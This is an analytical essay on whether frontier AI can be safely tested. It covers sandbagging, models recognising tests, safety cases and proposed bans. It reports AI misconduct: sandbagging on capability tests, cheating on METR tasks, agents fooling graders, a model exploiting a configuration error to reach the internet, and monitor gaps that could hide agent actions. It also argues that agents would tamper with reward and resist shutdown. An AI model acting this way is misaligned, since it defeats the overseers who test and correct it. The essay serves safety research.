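Both assumptions behind substitute tasks can fail, and the assumption that the system does its best is harder to check. Grey and Segerie describe research in which models sandbagged, deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on general tests. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging.

Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro, using automated checks and reading some of the transcripts. The model sometimes recognised that its surroundings were artificial. When a calculator gave wrong answers, for instance, it reasoned that tests like this usually expect a model to stick with the tool provided. The company found no sandbagging, which is evidence about that model.

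A model that was very good at stealth might be able to fake failure on stealth tests and get the same score as a model with no stealth ability. Testers can therefore trust a low score only if they already have reason to think the model couldn't fake it, and the main reason is that its recent predecessors couldn't. So evidence from the substitute task also depends on extrapolating from weaker systems.

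Comparing scores across successive models gives testers some protection. A model that is better than its predecessor at nearly everything but worse at one dangerous skill deserves a closer look. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models at working out which emails a monitor was checking. The drop may well have an innocent explanation, because people in the original study also did badly at this task by persisting with the wrong strategy. Still, testers need to explain the drop before they treat the low score as reassuring.

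Testers can use training to force a model to try harder, as they can with a red team's AI helper, at least when the task is harmless, such as evading a simulated email monitor.

### Abilities that arrive after the test

A model that tries and fails at a task may succeed later with more training or better tools, as GPT-4 Turbo did at exploiting software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model can also pick up a missing skill from material it reads while working, so a model that barely fails at every part of a dangerous task may be closer to completing the whole task than it appears.

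The stealth and situational-awareness results show the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, averaged 65 points on the meeting task, compared with 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models failed the situational-awareness tasks mostly because they didn't notice the hidden limit, and their success rose dramatically when Phuong and colleagues told them about the relevant settings. A user or another program could give a released model the same hint in a sentence.

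New abilities can also appear between rounds of testing, so Google DeepMind keeps a "safety buffer". It sets an alert threshold somewhat below the level of ability it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next round will reach the dangerous level.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that relying on milder abilities as a warning can fail. The gap between the milder ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than expected, so models gain both between tests. Or a single improvement may produce both at once, with no earlier warning. They think the assumption that milder abilities reliably come first is unjustified. Their criticism seems too strong as a general claim, since models have usually shown some skill at a task before mastering it, but neither they nor Google DeepMind can say how wide the gap will be for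 a particular ability.

Expert predictions help little with this. When Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath problems in late 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to resist AI for at least several years. Grey and Segerie note that OpenAI's o3 model solved 25.2% a couple of months later. Mathematics problems are harmless, but nothing suggests that dangerous skills improve more predictably.

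Developers sometimes extrapolate between models instead of repeating every test. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) concluded that the model was unlikely to reach any dangerous threshold, mainly because the more generally capable Gemini 3.1 Pro hadn't reached one. The company tested its hacking ability separately and judged that it had no meaningful new abilities relevant to severe risks. The conclusion was probably right, but a more generally capable model isn't always more capable at the skill being tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at several kinds of agent work, scoring 83.6% against 78.2% on a benchmark of multistep tool use, and the stealth and situational-awareness tasks also involve agent work.

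Extrapolation can fail for safety measures as well as for abilities. Developers have already seen a measure work less well on one generation of models than on the previous one.

### When the tasks are too short

METR estimates how well a model works unaided by testing it on tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours. It fits a curve to the results to find the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. This works only if some tasks are so long that the model often fails them. Otherwise the 50% point lies beyond the data, and METR has to extrapolate. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

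GPT-5.6 Sol reached that limit in June, and it also cheated, getting credit for tasks by means the testers hadn't intended. METR put its time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating runs as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours.

A model that can handle 11 hours of skilled work might be able to carry out a short attack, while one that can handle 270 hours could run a project that takes a person nearly seven working weeks. METR did not treat any of the figures as a reliable estimate. But the results show that the model was good at finding gaps in a test, which may be more relevant to whether it could escape from a container than the length of its time horizon.

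Longer tasks would raise the limit, but they take a long time to make. Someone has to write a task that lasts seven weeks, and skilled people have to complete it so that METR can measure how long it takes. A more capable model might come out before they finish.

### Small steps

Developers could limit how far they have to extrapolate by raising ability a little at a time. They would train a slightly stronger system, test it and its safety measures, fix what failed, and only then go further. If the steps are small enough, each new system is so similar to one they already understand that the earlier evidence applies well to it. The premise that earlier evidence settles nothing then becomes much less plausible.

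How small the steps need to be depends on the distance between the first failure that people can notice and the first failure that they couldn't recover from. Developers have to find a problem and fix it within that distance. If b is the distance, v is the speed at which ability grows, T is the longest time between tests and R is the time needed for repairs, they need

b > v × (T + R)

Suppose an ability doubles every four months and developers set their alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level. The buffer is two doublings, or eight months. If they test every three months, they might discover three months late that the ability has crossed the alarm level, which leaves five months for repairs. If the doubling time falls to two months, the buffer lasts four months and the same delay leaves only one month. They can test more often, but repairs may take as long as before.

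AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra, released less than two months later, always did. For that skill, one model generation was too large a step. Developers could take smaller steps by testing several versions during a single training run. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for managing severe risks, provides for tests of this kind.

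The framework also accounts for faster progress. If the buffer becomes too small, the company may test more often or change its alert thresholds. It may also change a threshold after a model crosses it, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This is sensible when the original threshold was a poor guess, but a company racing its competitors could make the same decision for worse reasons.

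The buffer is also less clearly defined for stealth and situational awareness than for other abilities. Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has treated them as a "tracked" level, meaning one that could bring significant but not severe harm. Its framework defines alert thresholds only for the more serious "critical" levels. For tracked levels, testers are to assess how close a model is to reaching them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the definition of the stealth and situational awareness level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model has reached it.

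The framework requires a full assessment before a new leading model's first release outside the company, with exceptions for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. That is early enough to address misuse by outsiders, but it may be too late for a misaligned system because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, training such a system and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control. Small steps therefore have to include tests before internal use, especially if employees will give the system access to the company's code.

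People who favour this approach expect early failures to be visible because, as Marks argued, systems will probably start deceiving people before they are good at it. They expect these failures to be survivable because a system that can barely get through one barrier probably can't get through several, and because people will still have earlier systems that they understand and can use to help.

The events of 2026 mostly support them, since OpenAI's agents left a record of what they were doing and Hugging Face recovered. But Anthropic found its earliest case only about three months after it happened. A failure has to be visible soon enough to stop the next step, so T should include the time it takes to notice a failure as well as the interval between tests.

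Small steps work best for skills that people can measure accurately and that cause gradually more harm as they improve, such as hacking well-defended companies. They are least reliable for stealth and situational awareness, because a system with enough of both could make the results of every later test look better than they should. Developers therefore have the most reason to slow down before a system passes tests of those two abilities. Google DeepMind's results suggest that situational awareness is improving faster than stealth, so there may still be time, but outsiders can't judge how much unless the company publishes its scores.

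Keeping steps small may also become harder as AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. The speed v would then depend partly on the systems being tested, and Barnett and Thiergart worry that human testers would struggle to keep up, or even to know which abilities to test for. Developers could still keep the buffer by pausing between steps until the tests and repairs are done, but a competitor that doesn't pause would get ahead of them.

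## Arguments that stand in for a trial

A developer that pauses between steps still has to decide when to continue. By then it may have a model that left every decoy alone, a red team that couldn't get out of the container, and low scores on the substitute tasks. None of these results alone shows that the next step is safe, though one may cover a gap in another. A safety case combines such results in a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

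Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases*.

The developer claims that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period is below some threshold, for example 0.1%, and an evaluator such as a regulator judges the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

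### Claims, subclaims and evidence

Engineers start from a top claim and break it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For an office lift, the top claim might be that the public can safely use it for the next year. One subclaim would be that the cables will hold the heaviest likely load, and the evidence would be a load test. The engineers also have to explain why a test done today is evidence of the cables' strength eleven months later.

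It is easy to leave out the explanation of why the evidence supports a claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that an AI developer first describe everything it wants to put into use, including the monitoring software and the staff who review alerts. The developer then replaces "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the model. After that, it assesses whether each part could cause one of those outcomes alone, and whether several parts could do so together.

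### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants its newest model to write and test code on the company's own computers for three months. The company most wants to rule out the model copying itself to outside computers, which it can't let the model try. The company's top claim is that the chance of this happening in that time is below 0.1%.

Clymer and colleagues describe several types of argument that could support such a claim. The company could argue that the model cannot copy itself out, that it is contained, or that it is trustworthy. Any one of these arguments would be enough if it were sound.

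| Argument | Subclaim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | The model fails the substitute tasks, even after training to pass them | Test |
| Unable | Any model that could copy itself out would pass those tasks | Reasoning |
| Unable | The model won't gain the ability during the three months | Reasoning, with some evidence from earlier models |
| Contained | A red team with the model's access couldn't get the files out | Test |
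| Contained | The model wouldn't find a route that the red team missed | Reasoning |
| Contained | Staff respond to alerts in time | Test, through drills |
| Trustworthy | The model left the decoys alone | Test |
| Trustworthy | It would also leave a real opportunity alone | Reasoning |

For the inability argument, Clymer and colleagues want developers to train the model on human demonstrations of the substitute tasks. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it lacks the skill, at least for the strategies people demonstrated. The harder requirement is that the red team that chose the tasks must be nearly as good as the model and its users at thinking up strategies. Clymer and colleagues admit that this could be hard to justify, since users will write software around the model that the red team never thought of. Google DeepMind made a short inability argument when it defended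 Gemini 3 Pro based on its stealth tests.

The containment argument starts from the conservative assumption that the model pursues its best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. Its weak point is that a model far more capable than the red team may find a strategy the team missed.

Trustworthiness is the hardest of these to argue for. A developer could try to show that the model would cause a catastrophe only if it were waiting for a good moment, and then that it isn't waiting. Or the developer could try to show that the model internally represents whether an action is safe, and then read that representation. Clymer and colleagues think both would probably require fundamental research advances. They expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on containment, and on trustworthiness as systems become more powerful. By then, developers' most important claims will also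 be the hardest to test.

Multiplying the arguments' chances of error can understate the risk that they are all wrong, because the errors may share a cause. Suppose the inability argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, the containment argument 10% and the trustworthiness argument 30%. If the errors were independent, there would be only a 0.6% chance that all three were wrong. But a model that failed the substitute tasks on purpose would make both the inability and trustworthiness arguments wrong. If that were the only way for the inability argument to be wrong, the figure would be 2%. Even if all three were wrong, the model might not copy itself out, but the company would have no sound argument that it wouldn't.

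### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new and complex behaviour.

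The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, gives many of the details. Developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a run. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its thoughts from monitors. For containment, OpenAI wants to attack its containers repeatedly, using versions of the model saved during the training run. As with any untrusted helper, a model that reports no weaknesses could be holding back.

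Other rules seem to respond directly to the summer's incidents. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Staff must store records of agents' actions in a form no one can alter. A colleague writes a dissenting report looking for flaws in the case, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must begin its plan for pausing every affected run.

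The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that month after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, three days after the guidelines came out. Three days is very little time to prepare a full safety case, although staff may have been working on the documents throughout the pause. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

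The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI really carried it out. Outsiders will soon be able to check some of it. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that Apollo Research will examine:

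- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Together these amount to a trustworthiness argument. Much depends on the last claim, because a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence if models could subvert safeguards without leaving detectable reasoning. Apollo will have six people working on this for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

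### The engineers' complaint

Feakins and colleagues work on safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name without much of the method. They write that a plane is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. Tests, such as simulating a bird hitting a propeller, are one step among many. In their view, a safety case should begin with the design and last until the system is retired, but AI safety cases are mostly arguments, made at release, that nobody has found a serious problem.

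Critics warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. AI researchers usually recommend safety cases because other industries have used them for decades, but critics argue that this record is no reason to adopt an AI version that leaves out the techniques those industries use.

This criticism seems right about much of the 2024 work, which focused on release decisions. OpenAI's guidelines partly address it, since they apply during training and allow new evidence to overturn a case, but they don't cover design decisions made before reinforcement learning begins.

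AI developers may not be able to follow the aerospace example even if they wanted to. Aircraft engineers know which design decisions make a wing stronger and roughly by how much. AI developers have much weaker theories about which training decisions make a model trustworthy, so they judge those decisions mainly by testing the result. As an example of reducing a risk, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo that lowered the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. But training of this kind has also made a model more likely to mention being tested.

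Safety engineers rate a risk by combining its probability with its severity. This creates a difficulty when the harm is human extinction, because even a negligible probability seems to produce an infinite risk. British regulators usually ask for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that a company may stop when further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Nobody knows what that standard would permit when one company pays to reduce a risk that everyone bears.

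Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects auditors to fall back on unprincipled judgements while companies press them to approve the next model. One could reply that a rule requiring a case nobody can make would stop the model, as intended, but Westover worries that in practice the standard would be relaxed instead. The dissenting report and the vetoes at OpenAI should help, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company.

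### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose a developer does produce a convincing case, and calculates that the chance of disaster is one in a million. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why nobody should simply accept that number. It is the risk if the argument is sound, and the argument might not be. The total risk is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

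Say there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. Then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The total risk is about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the claimed figure and very slightly above the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would hardly change if the developer collected more evidence and cut its claimed risk to one in a billion.

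The 10% needs explaining, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If the argument fails, we are left with our estimate of the risk without it. For an ordinary chatbot, that might be close to zero. For a system that is superhuman in every domain, people's estimates differ enormously, and the choice between 0.1% and 50% matters far more than anything in the developer's calculation.

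The chance of a flaw is also hard to estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the rate at which scientific journals retract papers as a rough guide, though many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguished errors in the theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. In the copying example, the theory that anything able to escape would pass the substitute tasks might be false, the company's plan of its network might omit a connection, or someone might have made an arithmetic mistake.

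Omitted connections occur in practice. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. Before the monitoring flaw was found, any safety case that relied on complete monitoring of those systems would have been unsound, even if the rest of the case had been prepared carefully.

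A developer can lower the total risk by having others attack the argument, which is the purpose of OpenAI's dissenting report, or by finding a separate argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each had an independent 1% chance of a flaw, both would fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the total risk would fall to about one in 90,000. But people who made one mistake may well have made a related one. If the second argument failed in a fifth of the cases where the first did, the total risk would be about one in 5,000.

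None of these inputs is a measurement, and the formula can't make them more accurate. It is most useful as a check on very small probabilities. It also applies to very high ones, since an argument that a system will almost certainly cause a disaster may also be flawed.

### Setting fire to the sky

In the summer of 1942, physicists preparing to design an atomic bomb met in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from that fusion would set off more fusion, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this wouldn't happen. The physicists couldn't safely check this by experiment, because only exploding the bomb would fully reproduce the conditions.

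Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first explosion. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are greater, the fire dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react under such conditions, so they assumed a reaction rate they considered extravagantly high. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one, which would have required bombs far larger than any then planned. They added that another process would remove energy even at that temperature, but they wanted more work done because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

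This was a good argument, mainly because its weakest input was an upper limit, so it held as long as the true reaction rate was no higher than assumed. Its conclusion was also right. But eight years later, designers at the same laboratory badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb because they wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of the lithium in its fuel, would contribute almost nothing. Two cases are too few to show how often expert calculations fail, but they make a 1% chance of a flaw look optimistic for a new kind of device.

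An AI developer can sometimes calculate an upper limit on a harm without running a test. Suppose a model is a one-terabyte file and the company's network physically can't send out more than five gigabytes a day. At most about 450 gigabytes could leave in three months, which is less than half the file. This holds however clever the model is, unless it can shrink the file or get around the limit. The limit doesn't prevent other harms, because a persuasive message or a piece of malicious code can fit in a few kilobytes. Nobody knows of a similar limit for most harms that a superhuman system might cause. Such a system might also look for ways around a limit, a problem that physicists didn't face when they calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the air.

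### Proof

Mathematical proof is the strongest form of argument, and programmers sometimes prove that software works. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of code did what their specification required. The work, including building the tools, took roughly 20 person-years.

A proof like this rules out a class of errors, and containers would be much safer if more of their software had one. But the original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked properly and that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. In 2014 researchers showed that rapidly reading one row of a computer's memory can change the contents of neighbouring rows. A software proof that assumes reliable memory does not rule out this kind of attack, and a superhuman hacker would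 have good reason to look for one.

Proving things about the AI system itself is much harder. Nobody has written a mathematical definition of "does no serious harm", and a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, since people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software.

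*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers write a mathematical model of the world and a definition of acceptable outcomes. A verifier would then check that the AI's actions satisfy the definition in that model. This might work well for a machine with a narrow job, such as controlling a chemical plant. For a system that deals with people, the model would have to include how people react, and it could get those reactions wrong. In the terms used by Ord and his colleagues, the proof reduces the chance of an error in the calculation but not in the model.

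There is also a well-known argument that proof can't work at all. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. They relied on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

If the harm-checker existed, we could use it to determine whether any given harmless program stops. We would write a new program that runs the original and then does something harmful, and use the harm-checker on the new program. The new program would cause harm only if the original stops. But Turing proved that no program can determine in every case whether a program stops, so the harm-checker can't exist.

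The proof is correct, but it has limited importance for containing a particular AI system. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but people can still prove that many individual programs are harmless. A checker that refused every program it couldn't prove safe would never approve a harmful one, though it would also refuse some safe ones. Turing's result also concerns programs with unlimited time and memory. A company could decide to stop a system after a week, and one can in principle determine whether a program stops within a week. The practical obstacle is that a cautious checker would probably refuse a useful AI agent.

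### A judge that doesn't act

Clymer and colleagues include one more type of argument, deference, for systems too complex for people to assess. If an AI adviser is at least as reliable as human decision-makers, its judgement that another system is safe counts as evidence, much as the judgement of human experts does for regulators. But the developer first needs a trustworthiness argument for the adviser.

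*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes an adviser that might be easier to trust. This "Scientist AI" has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. One part produces theories that explain what people have observed, and another uses those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Because the system considers many theories at once, its answers should remain uncertain when plausible theories disagree.

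An AI without goals could judge an agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability were too high. If the design works, it would remove the main danger of testing, because a failure would be a wrong answer instead of an escape. Testers could ask the judge about anything at its full capability. Without goals, it would also have no reason to sandbag or wait for an opportunity to cause harm.

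A system this capable might still have goals. Developers would train it on records of people pursuing goals, and predicting such people well may require something close to planning on their behalf. If its answers affect what happens, rewarding it for accurate predictions could also teach it to make them come true. Bengio and his co-authors take this kind of problem seriously, and training could avoid some of it by scoring only predictions that nobody acts on. But someone would then need to check that the training had worked, which raises the same difficulty of testing a disposition.

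Testers can check the judge's predictions about ordinary events, but not about catastrophes that have never happened. An agent may propose an action precisely because the judge has underestimated its danger. If the agent is better than the judge at finding such actions, the judge may miss them, as a weak red team would. Small risks also add up. Suppose the judge allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and the agent takes a million actions a day. If every action carried the maximum allowed risk and the risks were independent, the chance of serious harm on the first day would be about 63%.

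With a much stricter limit, the judge would have to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-million chance for events it has never seen. It might well refuse most of what the agent was built to do. The agent would then be safe but do very little, and the company would have a commercial reason to raise the limit.

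## Declining to build or run what cannot be safely tested

A developer that can neither test a system safely nor argue convincingly that it is safe can still decide not to run it, or not to build it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) proposed making this a legal requirement for one class of AI.

Long-term planning agents are algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. An AI that runs a company to maximise its share price over ten years would be one.

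### Why such an agent would take control of its reward

The paper's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose a company builds a very capable agent to run its warehouses and gives it a reward of 1 on each day that every order goes out on time. A computer sends the agent this reward as a number. The agent can earn the reward by sending out the orders, or it can take over the computer and set the number itself. Taking over the computer would earn more reward, because the number would then stay at its maximum whatever happened to the orders.

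Tampering would backfire if the company noticed and switched the agent off. An agent that expects people to withhold its reward at some point therefore has a strong incentive to "take humans out of the loop, if it has the opportunity", as Cohen and colleagues put it.

Michael Cohen, the paper's first author, explained the rest of the argument on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024. Once the agent controlled its reward, it would try to minimise its chance of ever being interrupted, and it could always lower that chance further by using more energy. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

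He based this on an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, which assumes an agent that

- forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do;
- gathers information whenever it is worth more than it costs;
- doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with its reward signal would pay;
- can experiment with that signal cheaply.

There also has to be some way for the agent to take over. Cohen doesn't claim that every AI agent would meet these conditions.

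The third assumption is the most doubtful. People learn from rewards too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a 1954 experiment in which researchers directly stimulated the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and compares this with people taking drugs. But many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked. Cohen admits that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He still expects capable AI agents to be different, because reinforcement learning is designed to make them pursue reward, and an agent that considers different possible sources of its reward should collect more of it.

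This is a reason to expect tampering, but it doesn't show that an agent rewarded for good warehouse work would care about the number rather than the work. The case for a ban can still hold, because an agent that cared only about the warehouses and planned years ahead would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Cohen and colleagues therefore apply their argument to long-term planning agents in general.

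### Why tests would miss it

A superhuman agent's best plan is to do its job well in a test that gives it no opportunity to take control, but it might take control if the test gives it a real opportunity. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) presents this as the central dilemma.

Cohen expects staged opportunities to work only on agents that don't recognise them. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method works on the most advanced agents of the day, and he thinks the results would predictably not apply to agents that recognise tests. But the research would still be worth doing, because an agent might take a decoy before it became good enough at spotting them.

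He also rejects a plan in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If the strong agent gained control of the rewards, it could offer its supervisors the maximum reward for doing nothing, which is more than people can offer. He is much more optimistic about supervisors that imitate people, since he expects them to behave roughly like an organisation of humans.

### What the ban would cover

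Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Banning only their release wouldn't be enough, because someone could steal a finished agent, or it could escape during testing.

Cohen would write the definition into law, list the abilities that would let an agent escape control, and estimate what it takes to train an agent with those abilities. The law would exempt systems trained with far less computing power and systems that only imitate human behaviour. Other countries could sign treaties that allow for verification, or the United States could restrict their access to the necessary hardware. The ban would be relaxed if researchers found a way to verify that such an agent was safe.

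Enforcing this rule doesn't depend on how the agent behaves in a test. Under an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers would pause together in response to worrying evaluation results. A system could avoid triggering that pause by deliberately doing badly on the evaluations, but it couldn't hide how much computing power its developers had used.

### Where the line would go

The word "sufficiently" leaves open the hardest question, which is where to set the limit. On the podcast Cohen suggested exempting systems trained with fewer than some number of mathematical operations, perhaps "10 to the 20 something" or "10 to the 30 something". He was speaking loosely, but those figures differ by a factor of about ten billion. He accepts that any limit would catch some harmless systems, and he doubts that anyone can draw the boundary tightly.

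Models such as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think can also do better by reasoning for longer, without more training. For this reason, *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, objects to computing thresholds and would instead regulate agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. These sequences are closer to what matters, but someone has to run an agent to see which ones it can carry out, so the regulator would still depend on a test.

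The boundary between planning agents and other systems is also blurry. In an online discussion of Bengio's Scientist AI proposal, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one commenter describes a spectrum in which training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes, the longer those outcomes take, and the more of the world the system must act through to reach them. A law could set a cut-off on this spectrum, as speed limits do, but companies would have a strong incentive to design systems that fall just below it.

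The right cut-off also depends on how hard the world is to take over. Cohen points out that people could make this harder, so that an AI would need more intelligence to escape their control, or could drift into a world where slightly more than human intelligence is enough.

### Whether current systems are such agents

In 2024 Cohen called chatbots "a kind of unholy hybrid". He considered them weak reinforcement learners because, despite some reinforcement learning, most of their ability came from imitating human text. By 2026 reinforcement learning was among the main things OpenAI paused when it became worried about its models.

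The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something like what the argument predicts when they tried to fool their grader. But some of them were willing to fail their own tasks to help the others, which an agent maximising its own reward wouldn't do, and the investigators didn't report any agent making plans for after the evaluation. These agents can hardly be called long-term planners, and the proposed ban might not have covered any system of 2026. That makes the ban hard to pass, because lawmakers would be forbidding something that doesn't clearly exist, but if they wait until it does, the ban will come too late to prevent it from being built.

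### When a risky test is worth running

A ban treats every test of such an agent as not worth its risk. Whether that is right depends on four probabilities:

- f, the chance that the safety measure is flawed;
- h, the chance of disaster if people rely on a flawed measure;
- s, the chance that the test reveals a flaw if there is one;
- t, the chance that the test itself causes the disaster.

Relying on the measure without a test carries a risk of f × h. If developers test first, and always repair a flaw that they find, the risk is about

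f × (1 − s) × h + t

The test is an improvement only if t < f × s × h, meaning that it must cause less risk than it removes.

With the invented values f = 0.1, h = 0.5, s = 0.4 and t = 0.001, untested use carries a 5% risk. Testing reduces this to 3% but adds 0.1% of its own, for a total of 3.1%. The test is worth running, and would still reduce the total risk if it were almost twenty times as dangerous.

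If the system usually recognises the test and behaves well in it, s falls. With the other numbers unchanged, the test is not worth running if s is below 2%. At 1%, testing first gives a total risk of 5.05%, slightly higher than the risk without testing. At zero, no test with any risk is worth running, although a harmless one takes only time and money.

For a barrier, s and t aren't independent, because the test reveals a flaw when the system gets through. Let c be the chance that getting through during the test leads to disaster. If that is the only danger, t = f × s × c, and the condition simplifies to c < h. The test is then worth running if an escape during it is less likely to end in disaster than one in ordinary use. This will usually be true, because testers run fewer copies and watch them. It might be false for a system so capable that a single escaped copy could cause disaster by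 itself. An unnoticed escape would be worse still, since it would add to t but not to s.

The inequality only compares testing a system with using it untested, so a test can be worthwhile even if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Declining to build or run the system avoids its risk but also gives up its benefits. At a 3.1% risk of disaster, proceeding makes sense only if the disaster would be less than about 32 times as bad as the benefits are good. That might be true of an expensive outage, but it is hardly plausible for human extinction.

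Not proceeding can also be temporary. If six months of extra work on the safety measure halved f, the risk after testing would fall from 3.1% to 1.6%. A delay in which nobody improved the measure or the tests would leave it at 3.1%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he opposed a slowdown in 2023 for this reason. He compares aligning the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

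### Rivals and lost benefits

A developer that stops may leave the work to a less careful rival. Suppose a rival will build a similar system without testing it, at a 5% risk of disaster. If the careful developer stops, the total risk is 5%. If it goes ahead with a 3.1% risk of its own, and the two risks are independent, the total is about 7.9%. Going ahead therefore makes the world safer only if it changes what the rival does or limits the damage. In this example, it would have to cut the rival's risk to below 2%.

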